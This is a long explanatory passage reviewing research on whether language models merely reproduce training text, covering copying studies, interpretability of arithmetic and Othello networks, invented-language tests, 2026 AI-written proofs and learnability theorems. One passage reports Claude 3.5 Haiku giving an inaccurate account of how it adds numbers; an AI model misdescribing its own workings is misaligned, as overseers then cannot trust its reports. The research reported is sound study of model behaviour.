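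In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues reported the first large study of this kind. They gave several models the openings of documents the models had not seen, and compared the models' continuations with the human-written originals. Three of the models had trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. A fourth, GPT-2, had trained on 7.7 billion words from the web.

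Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, did this on a larger scale. They built an index that let them search all 334 billion tokens of the Pile for runs of any length, and used it to check text generated by Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. They first tried to use documents set aside from the Pile as the human baseline, but a quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete.

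| Study | Length of run | New in human text | New in model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | 2 words | 6% | 2–3% |
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | 3 words | 31% | 17–22% |
| Merrill and colleagues, Pythia 12B | 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| Merrill and colleagues, Pythia 12B | 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| Merrill and colleagues, Pythia 12B | 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

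The studies disagree about how original models are compared with people. McCoy and colleagues found that models were less original than people in short runs and more original in runs of more than six words. Merrill and colleagues found the reverse, and suggest that their larger models and training data may explain the difference. The method of choosing tokens may also matter. McCoy and colleagues limited each choice to the 40 most probable words, and Merrill and colleagues found that such restrictions make text less original. At a temperature of 0.5, which favors probable tokens, only 71% of Pythia's ten-token runs were new.

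Both studies contradict the literal reproduction claim. Every model that McCoy and colleagues tested produced text in which most runs of five or more words were new. GPT-2 invented words such as "IKEA-ness", and 74% of the sentences from one of the Wikipedia models had a grammatical structure not found in its training data. Both studies also found long copies. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words, and Pythia copied software licences that occur thousands of times in the Pile.

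Unlike the two earlier studies, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots answering requests. Aerni and colleagues gave commercial models from 2024 ordinary tasks, such as writing a travel blog or explaining how to set up a web server. The companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in passages of at least 50 characters that exactly matched this web text. For people doing similar tasks, the median was zero.

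Some of these matches were stock phrases that anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were too specific to be coincidences. Models also matched the web almost twice as much when writing about news events from before their training ended as when writing about later ones, which suggests that some matches came from memorized text. Only about 0.01% of the texts contained matches of 1,000 characters.

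Copying complicates the human figures. Among film reviews by people, 135 matched text on the web for at least 80% of their length, and Aerni and colleagues found that 101 of these were copies of older reviews on the same site.

Counting exact matches misses paraphrase. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they got no passages long enough to count, but the model wrote its own version of the opening with the same characters and events. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared meanings instead in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They used software that represents passages with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and searched the whole training data of two families of small models for the closest match to each piece of output. They then divided the similarity by the typical figure for new human writing, so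 a score of 1 means the model's text is as close to its training data as new human writing typically is.

When models continued a human-written document, the older family scored about 1 and the newer one slightly more. Both stayed closer to their training data when they wrote without one. Merrill and colleagues mostly let Pythia write from an empty prompt, so their figures may overstate how much models copy in ordinary use. Davydov and colleagues tested models with at most 1.7 billion weights, and nobody can repeat the experiment on the leading commercial models without access to their training data.

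A model that strings words together at random will score very high for novelty, so new text is not necessarily good. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions from stories by people and by models. The writers looked at the quarter of expressions whose wording was rarest in the models' training data and judged about 91% of them not to be creative, because they either made no sense in context or were unremarkable. For example, GPT-5 described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs".

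A better test is whether models can produce text that is both new and correct. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tasks in which models had to follow the rules of invented languages, including a version of English with an unusual rule for word order. To check whether the models could have memorized the answers, the researchers searched the web for phrases from the tasks. They also measured how much of each correct answer an n-gram model could have predicted using eight large collections of text. They conclude that memorization does not explain the models' success.

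### When everything counts as recombination

People who accept that language models write new sentences often say that those sentences still recombine old pieces. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) measures this with a Creativity Index, which is based on how much of a text a computer can rebuild from snippets on the web. The index can be computed for any text, and distinguished authors such as Ernest Hemingway score higher than other people. It is also good at telling machine text from human text. By this measure, human writing is also partly recombination, and writers differ in how much they recombine.

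Whether Pythia's output is a recombination of pieces of its training text, the Pile, depends on the length of the pieces. If the pieces are pairs of tokens, the description fits people slightly better than Pythia, because 95% of the pairs in the human text occurred in the Pile, compared with 92% of Pythia's. If the pieces are ten tokens long, the description is false of Pythia, because only 7% of its runs occurred there. In these data, any piece length that makes everything Pythia wrote a recombination also makes nearly everything people wrote one.

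The broadest version of the claim that language models only recombine their training text counts any new sequence of known tokens as a recombination. This version doesn't rule out any output, because most vocabularies include single characters. Known tokens can therefore spell out any text, including everything people have written and the answer to any problem a computer can solve.

The claim that a language model joins pieces of its training text rules nothing out unless its defenders specify how the model joins them. They could say that it follows counts of short phrases, as an n-gram model does. Searching for matching text cannot test this, because it is a claim about the process inside the model.

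## Whether trained models store answers or learn procedures

Researchers can study how a model arrives at its answers by examining the numbers inside the network while it runs and changing some of them to see how the output changes. They have worked out the complete procedure in a few very small networks. For large language models they have only partial accounts, mostly of arithmetic, so they also test these models on tasks whose answers are very unlikely to be in the training text.

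### A small network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 10 + 4 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Their "clock" had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 is 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible addition problems.

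The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums left out of its training. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". A stored list of the training answers would not have contained the answers to these sums, so by then the network was computing them.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as a rotation. At what they call frequency 14, the number 1 is 14/113 of a full turn, and any number n is n times that rotation. To add two numbers, the network combines their rotations. Full turns don't change the final position, just as multiples of 113 don't change the answer, so the rotations for 60 and 70 together end at the same position as the rotation for 17.

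The network represents each rotation by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

At frequency 14, w is 2π × 14/113. The network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For 60 + 70, the right answer is 17, which has a cosine of 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 25 is eight places further along the clock. At frequency 14, eight places is almost exactly one full turn, so 25 has a cosine of 0.998, but at frequency 35 its cosine is −0.99. The network adds up the results from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score about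 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on these rotations by removing individual frequencies from its output scores. Its predictions got much worse when they removed any of the five, and slightly better when they removed everything except the five.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the procedure looked like, they could see that it began to form after about 1,400 rounds of training. For the next 8,000 rounds, the network contained both memorized answers and an increasingly complete procedure, but it still did badly on new sums. Its accuracy on them jumped only when training removed the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to weight decay, a training rule that constantly pushes weights towards zero and so favors the procedure, which needs smaller weights than the memorized answers do. Their networks never made the jump without weight decay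 or some similar pressure.

For thousands of training rounds, therefore, anyone who tested only the network's outputs would have concluded that it had just memorized its training data. But the network was tiny and had a single task, and analyzing it took a lot of manual work. The result shows that training can replace stored answers with a procedure, but not how often this happens in a language model.

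Similar networks can learn to multiply on such a clock, but researchers at first found no tidy procedure in them because nearly every frequency seemed to play a part. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to how the researchers had ordered the numbers. On a seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. If we count places in this list from 0, the number 2 is at place 2 and the number 4 is at place 4. Adding the places gives 6, which takes us back to place 0, where we find 1. This is correct because 2 × 4 = 8 and 8 − 7 = 1. In this order, multiplication becomes addition and the network turns out to use only a few frequencies, so a network can look disorganized simply because nobody has yet found the right way to describe it.

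### A network with a map of the board

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) says that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. Researchers have tested this claim on the board game Othello, where the "world" is small enough to check completely. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't state each disc's current colour, and a reader has to work it out from the whole game.

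*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network received neither the rules nor the layout of the board. In new games, the move it ranked most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

Li and colleagues then trained another network without the games that start on square C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have relied on memorized games.

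To test whether the network represented the board internally, the researchers trained a "probe", a small program that predicts the colour of each square from the network's internal numbers. At best, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter on an untrained network.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then checked which moves the network predicted. The change cut the average difference between its predictions and the legal moves on the altered board from 2.68 moves to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained such a board, so the network could not have stored the moves that go with it.

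A simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums, had failed in these tests. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that it succeeds when trained to detect "my discs" and "my opponent's discs" instead of black and white ones. As with multiplication, the structure was simpler than it first appeared. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

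If an Othello board counts as a world, the parrot paper's statement is false for these networks. A defender of the paper can fairly answer that English records the world much less completely than a list of moves records a game, and that these experiments don't show that the network knows what a disc is.

### How large language models add

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models, did addition. They divided the network's activity into "features", each of which switches on for a recognizable kind of input. When the model was given 36 + 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another set worked out the last digit. In that set, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for numbers ending in 5. Together, the two sets gave 95.

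The model had memorized the sums of single digits, as people do. But such sums can be part of a procedure, like the table in Levesque's pamphlet. The feature for 6 and 9, for example, applies to 200 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100.

The researchers also found this feature active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the model could get the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. It predicted 1995, but when the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, it predicted 1998. If the model had memorized the citation, this swap should not have changed the year in this way.

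When researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in the network. The model had apparently learned to describe addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about that method.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that several openly available models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorizing the answers or following an algorithm. Most of the calculation happens in a small share of the network's units, called neurons. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. For example, one neuron in a late layer raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". No single neuron determines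 the answer. The right number gets the highest score because more of these heuristics support it than any other number.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a method closer to the 113-hour clock in three mid-sized language models. The models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by combining rotations.

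A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), suggests how these findings could fit together. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It also represents the months as a circle, and the researchers had expected it to answer by moving round that circle. The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, and the same neurons also add ordinary numbers, weekdays and hours.

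Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying internal representations from one prompt to another. When they copied the representation of the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the representation from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114.

Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, explains how the 28 neurons add in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and some larger numbers, each as a position on its own circle. The number 17 is at 1 on the first circle, 2 on the second and 7 on the third. To add 6 and 8, the neurons compute each remainder of the sum separately, getting 0, 4 and 4 on these three circles. Those remainders fit 14, 24 and 34, among other numbers, and the circles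 for the larger numbers distinguish between them.

A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but together with neurons for the other last digits, it forms part of a circle of ten. Some of the disagreement between "heuristics" and "trigonometry" may therefore be about how to describe the same neurons. The parrot argument depends on whether the rules cover all the cases, because only a complete set of rules for last digits works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that never occurred in the training text.

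Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly for intervals of up to a year, and most of its mistakes came when the answer fell in the following year. Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum from inside the network in 63% of their tests on questions the model got wrong. When asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, the model correctly added 10 and 20 but failed to turn 30 into a month. So a wrong answer does not show that a model has no procedure.

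These accounts are still incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to control the model's answer by moving numbers around them, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute. All this work concerns small sums, so it doesn't show what the models do with long numbers.

### Why familiar answers are easier

The cognitive scientist Thomas McCoy, who led the 2021 study of copying, has found that models do better when the right answer is something people are likely to write. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), he and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" became "png". GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages whose answers were probable sequences of words, but only 13% of those whose answers were improbable.

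Someone who carefully shifted each letter back would do equally well on both. GPT-4 evidently relied partly on which words are likely in English. That is different from looking up a stored answer, and people do something similar when they read bad handwriting. But it means GPT-4 was worse at applying the rule than its success on ordinary sentences suggested.

In 2024 McCoy and his colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. o1 did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer or the task was common.

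Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that "stochastic parrot" described earlier language models well but doesn't fit models like o1. Unlike a parrot, such a model can gain information from its own text by writing down a step, testing it and using the result. They still consider this reasoning brittle because the models lack common sense and contact with the world.

The change was less abrupt than they suggest. The networks that tracked Othello boards and converted August to 8 were not reasoning models, but they did more than repeat their training data. o1 also still showed some of the tendencies that McCoy had found in earlier models.

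### Following the rules of invented languages

If models do best with familiar text, a good test of whether they can follow a rule is one in which the right answer looks nothing like familiar text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* uses invented languages for this purpose. It defines the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" as the view that a model's behaviour comes down to statistics about which tokens occur together, surface patterns of syntax, and similar patterns of symbols. The researchers described each language to the models without giving sample answers, and collected 50 responses per task from each model. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, and Qwen3, which they tested both with and without its chain of thought.

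In one task, the models had to write a story in a language made up of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qj" and "zx". A model might produce these pairs merely because they were in its prompt, so a second version of the task included the same list of pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. The table gives the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the list. The researchers first removed text that was not part of the story, except from Llama's responses.

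| Model | English story, no list | English story, list in the prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with chain of thought | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three models clearly responded to the prompt's instructions about the list. But this is fairly weak evidence against the parrot hypothesis, because a model could write such a "story" by copying pairs from the prompt.

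Another task required an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". When the researchers also asked for this verb to feel random, all the models chose verbs less similar in meaning to the real ones. This differs from ordinary English, where neighbouring verbs tend to be related.

The translation tasks are more convincing because they have answer keys. In one, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copied the ending would get the tense wrong. The hardest task used digits and punctuation instead of words. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes "354075608095!", where 354 is "her", 756 is "mother's", 8 is "cat", 95! is "was happy", and the zeros separate the words. The models had to apply about 17 such rules at once.

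All the models did better than random strings on the first translation task. On the digit language, Qwen3 with its chain of thought had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 sometimes produced the exact answer. It is hard to see how statistics about neighbouring tokens could produce that string of digits, so these successes are strong evidence against the hypothesis as the researchers define it.

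The successes don't show what happened inside the models, and the researchers don't claim to have demonstrated reasoning. They also couldn't rule out that the commercial models had been exposed to the rules before, since ChatGPT seemed to recall part of a rule weeks after an early trial. Llama 3 was the only model in the study trained purely to predict text, and it gave the weakest results. The best evidence therefore comes from models that had further training, and Bender and Koller's definition of a language model doesn't cover those models.

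### Proofs of open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems offer a harder test, because there is no existing solution to copy. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI.

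The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that he had confirmed the proof with his own computer checks and had also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines.

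Claude had human help with this. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People had also created Lean and written the mathematics the model learned from.

Three days later, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson discussed them in a November 2026 post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar quantities computed from a square of numbers. If the top row is 1 and 2 and the bottom row is 3 and 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. As the square gets larger, the number of additions and multiplications needed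 for the determinant grows only polynomially. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with only polynomial growth. Both proofs came with versions in Lean.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can be found by searching through many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

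The proofs refute one version of the reproduction claim, that a model can only give answers somebody has already written down. They are also strong evidence against the idea that models stitch phrases together haphazardly. Even if each line of a 76,000-line proof had a 99.99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole proof would have only about a one in 2,000 chance of being right.

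A system can improve those odds by checking its work and trying again, so the checker may explain some of its success. Margaret Mitchell, who distinguishes language models from the systems built around them, could say that such a system is more than a parrot even if the model inside it is one. But a checker only rejects mistakes, so the model still has to propose steps good enough for the search to finish, and random recombination would take far too long.

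The proofs do not affect the broadest version of the claim, which counts any new arrangement of known tokens as a recombination. They also do not affect the claim that models understand nothing, because Searle's man could have done the same calculations on paper.

### Where models still fall back on existing work

Proving a famous conjecture is unlike most research, because the question is already clear and a computer can check the answer. On less clearly defined work, models still seem to rely heavily on existing ideas. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused earlier ideas, settled for their first attempts, and struggled to identify the most important findings.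 They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The reproduction claim is about what models can do, but Epoch's finding is evidence about what they tend to do. Reusing an idea also differs from copying text, and researchers routinely reuse ideas. Even so, the finding partly fits McCoy's results. Models do best when the familiar answer is right, and original research questions often have no familiar answer.

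It can also be hard to tell whether a result is new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

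Anthropic replied that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to a New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If so, Claude could not have reproduced the finding from those conversations. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, in which case they may have supplied the idea of where to look. Someone would need to examine the agents' instructions to settle the matter.

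## Whether training can find the programs a transformer can express

Training can produce real procedures, as it did in the small network that adds on a 113-hour clock. The universality proofs show that some setting of a transformer's weights will run any program. But training may never reach a setting that runs the right program, even when one exists.

### Right on short inputs and wrong on long ones

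In 2022, the computer scientist David Chiang and the mathematician Peter Cholak worked out by hand the weights of a transformer that correctly decides, in a single pass, whether a string of 0s and 1s of any length contains an odd number of 1s. Yet transformers that learn this simple task from short strings usually fail on longer ones. A network that had merely stored the answers for all 2,046 strings of one to ten digits would make no errors in training on them, so training would not correct it.

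Michael Hahn, who proved the 2020 result about this task, and Mark Rofin explained in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) why training tends to miss the general solution. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so the output has to depend sharply on every position. They proved that for long strings the weights that achieve this are isolated, meaning slightly different weights don't work. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to find isolated ones.

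In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues used a small programming language, whose basic operations match what a transformer's layers do easily, to predict which skills will carry over to longer inputs. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if a short program in this language does the task at every length. Counting has such a program, and transformers that learned to count on short inputs could also count on longer ones. Addition in its usual written form has no such program, and transformers failed at longer sums. They succeeded when the researchers wrote the answers with the units first and labelled each digit with its place.

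In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), Sean McLeish and colleagues gave every digit a code for its position within its number and trained a transformer on sums of up to 20 digits. It then got 99% of 100-digit sums right. A transformer can therefore fail on long sums because of how its input represents the digits. But the researchers chose this format because they already knew which procedure they wanted the network to learn, and a model trained on web text gets no such help with most tasks.

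### Multiplication with and without written steps

Sceptics often cite *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues that tested models on long multiplication and two other multi-step tasks. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. After extra training on products of small numbers, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but nearly always failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed the steps. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen, without learning a systematic method.

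In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), the computer scientist Eran Malach trained a much simpler network to multiply. It had 775 million weights and no attention. He trained it on three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers, with the long multiplication written out in full. On 1,000 other pairs, it got 96.9% of the products exactly right. GPT-4, which had no special training in writing out these steps, had scored 5.3% on four-digit products in an earlier study. Malach's result shows that a network doesn't need to be a transformer to learn four-digit multiplication if its training data contain enough of the intermediate steps. He tested only four-digit numbers, so the result may not extend to longer ones.

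A model can learn from written-out steps and later do without them. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on written-out multiplications, then gradually deleted the steps from the examples. They report that it could then give the product of two nine-digit numbers directly, with up to 99% accuracy. The same network did not get past four digits with ordinary training on questions and answers. Its design allowed the longer calculation in both cases, but only training with gradually deleted steps found the weights for it.

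General-purpose models have improved too. In September 2024 Deng found that o1, which writes out its reasoning, could multiply numbers of up to about nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o could do so only up to four.

### What Malach proved and what it costs

Malach also proved a theorem that helps explain why written steps make such a difference. It concerns linear predictors, which are far weaker than transformers. When the only tokens are 0 and 1, a linear predictor multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds the results, and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold.

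A linear predictor can't determine in one step whether exactly one of two digits, a and b, is 1. No choice of weights and threshold gives the right answer in all four cases. But it can do so with one intermediate token:

- Write c = 1 if a + b is at least 2, and otherwise c = 0.
- Write the answer 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and otherwise 0.

If a and b are both 1, then c is 1 and the final total is 0, so the answer is 0. If only one of them is 1, then c is 0 and the total is 1, so the answer is 1.

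Any program that runs in polynomial time can be split into a polynomial number of threshold steps like these. If the training data include the result of every step, the predictor can learn each step separately, using simple methods that have existed for decades. Malach uses this to prove that for every function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor will efficiently learn a close approximation.

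Training cannot practically find some of the programs a transformer can express if the data contain only inputs and final answers. Suppose each input is a random string of 100 digits, and the answer depends on whether an unknown selection of those digits contains an odd number of 1s. A guess that is wrong about even one digit of the selection gives the right answer only half the time, so a learner can't tell when it is close. For n digits, methods like those used to train neural networks need a number of steps that grows like 2^n.

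Intermediate results remove most of this difficulty. Malach calls the number of intermediate results a task needs its "length complexity". Using fewer steps can make a task much harder to learn. If each step combines two digits, the working takes up to 99 steps, and the learner has to find the first pair among 4,950. If each step combines ten digits, the working takes at most 11 steps, but the learner has to find the first group among about 17 trillion.

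The theorem's main limitation is that somebody must supply the intermediate steps. Malach's proof uses a different dataset for each function and creates it by running a program that already computes the function. The proof therefore shows that a predictor can copy a known program from a full record of its steps, but not that a model can discover a program nobody has, or that text from the web contains enough intermediate steps for a model to learn a program. Malach acknowledges that long records of this kind may be costly or impossible to get.

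Greater accuracy takes more training examples. For a 1,000-step calculation to go wrong at most 1% of the time, the proof requires an error rate of one in 100,000 at each step.

Malach infers that if some computer program could match human intelligence, training a next-token predictor on suitable data could in theory produce such a system. This follows from the theorem, but the data would have to record that program's internal steps, and people write down only a small part of their thinking. Training by reward needs less of this data, since the model writes its own steps and a program checks only the answer. But the model can learn this way only if some of its attempts already succeed, and Malach's theorem does not cover this kind of training.

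### A thousand moves without a mistake

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which sceptics have cited as evidence that models trained to write out long reasoning don't really reason. The researchers tested such models on puzzles that can be made harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of these puzzles, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

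Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 reliably solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten disks. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit.

An answer counted as correct only if every move was right. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve a seven-disk tower, which takes 127 moves, 28% of the time, but a ten-disk tower only about once in 30,000 attempts. A small, constant error rate can make accuracy collapse suddenly even in a model that has the right procedure.

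This explanation doesn't cover everything Apple found. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, which could be solved in 11. The researchers suggested that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, which would fit McCoy's finding that models do better on familiar tasks. The failure on the river puzzle is stronger evidence of a gap in what the models had learned than the collapse at ten disks.

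Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that some of the river puzzles had no solution and that the largest towers needed more text than the models could write. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk tower takes more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When he asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

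The objection about length is right for towers of 13 disks or more, but it doesn't explain the failures at ten disks, where a solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. Writing the program shows that a model has the method in some form, but the program appears in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence that the model could have worked it out. A model that can run its program also doesn't need to list the moves itself.

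*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) later showed that a language model can carry out the moves too. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their software asked for one move at a time, gave the model only the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Since the strategy was in the prompt, the experiment tested whether the model could follow a procedure, not whether it could find one. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are better evidence that a model can find one, because nobody could have put the solution in the prompt.

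### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Failed tests can only show what particular models have not learned. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove a limit on all models. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a kind of computation. But it argues that producing a system with human-like thinking by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required would grow too fast to be practical.

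They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

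Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in situation s. If people might show 2 of 100 possible behaviours, a random choice is right 2% of the time. The advantage ε(n) can be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia need only succeed with a probability that meets the same condition.

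Under the "Ingenia theorem", no method can do this in polynomial time, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. The input is a set of example strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program predicts them noticeably better than chance. The task is to determine which is true.

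If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Hirahara's problem. She would run it on the examples several times and test the best resulting program on new ones. If that program did better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, none would exist. Since Hirahara's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only in careless tests. They also rule out learning separate abilities and joining them together, because this would be another fast way to solve the whole problem.

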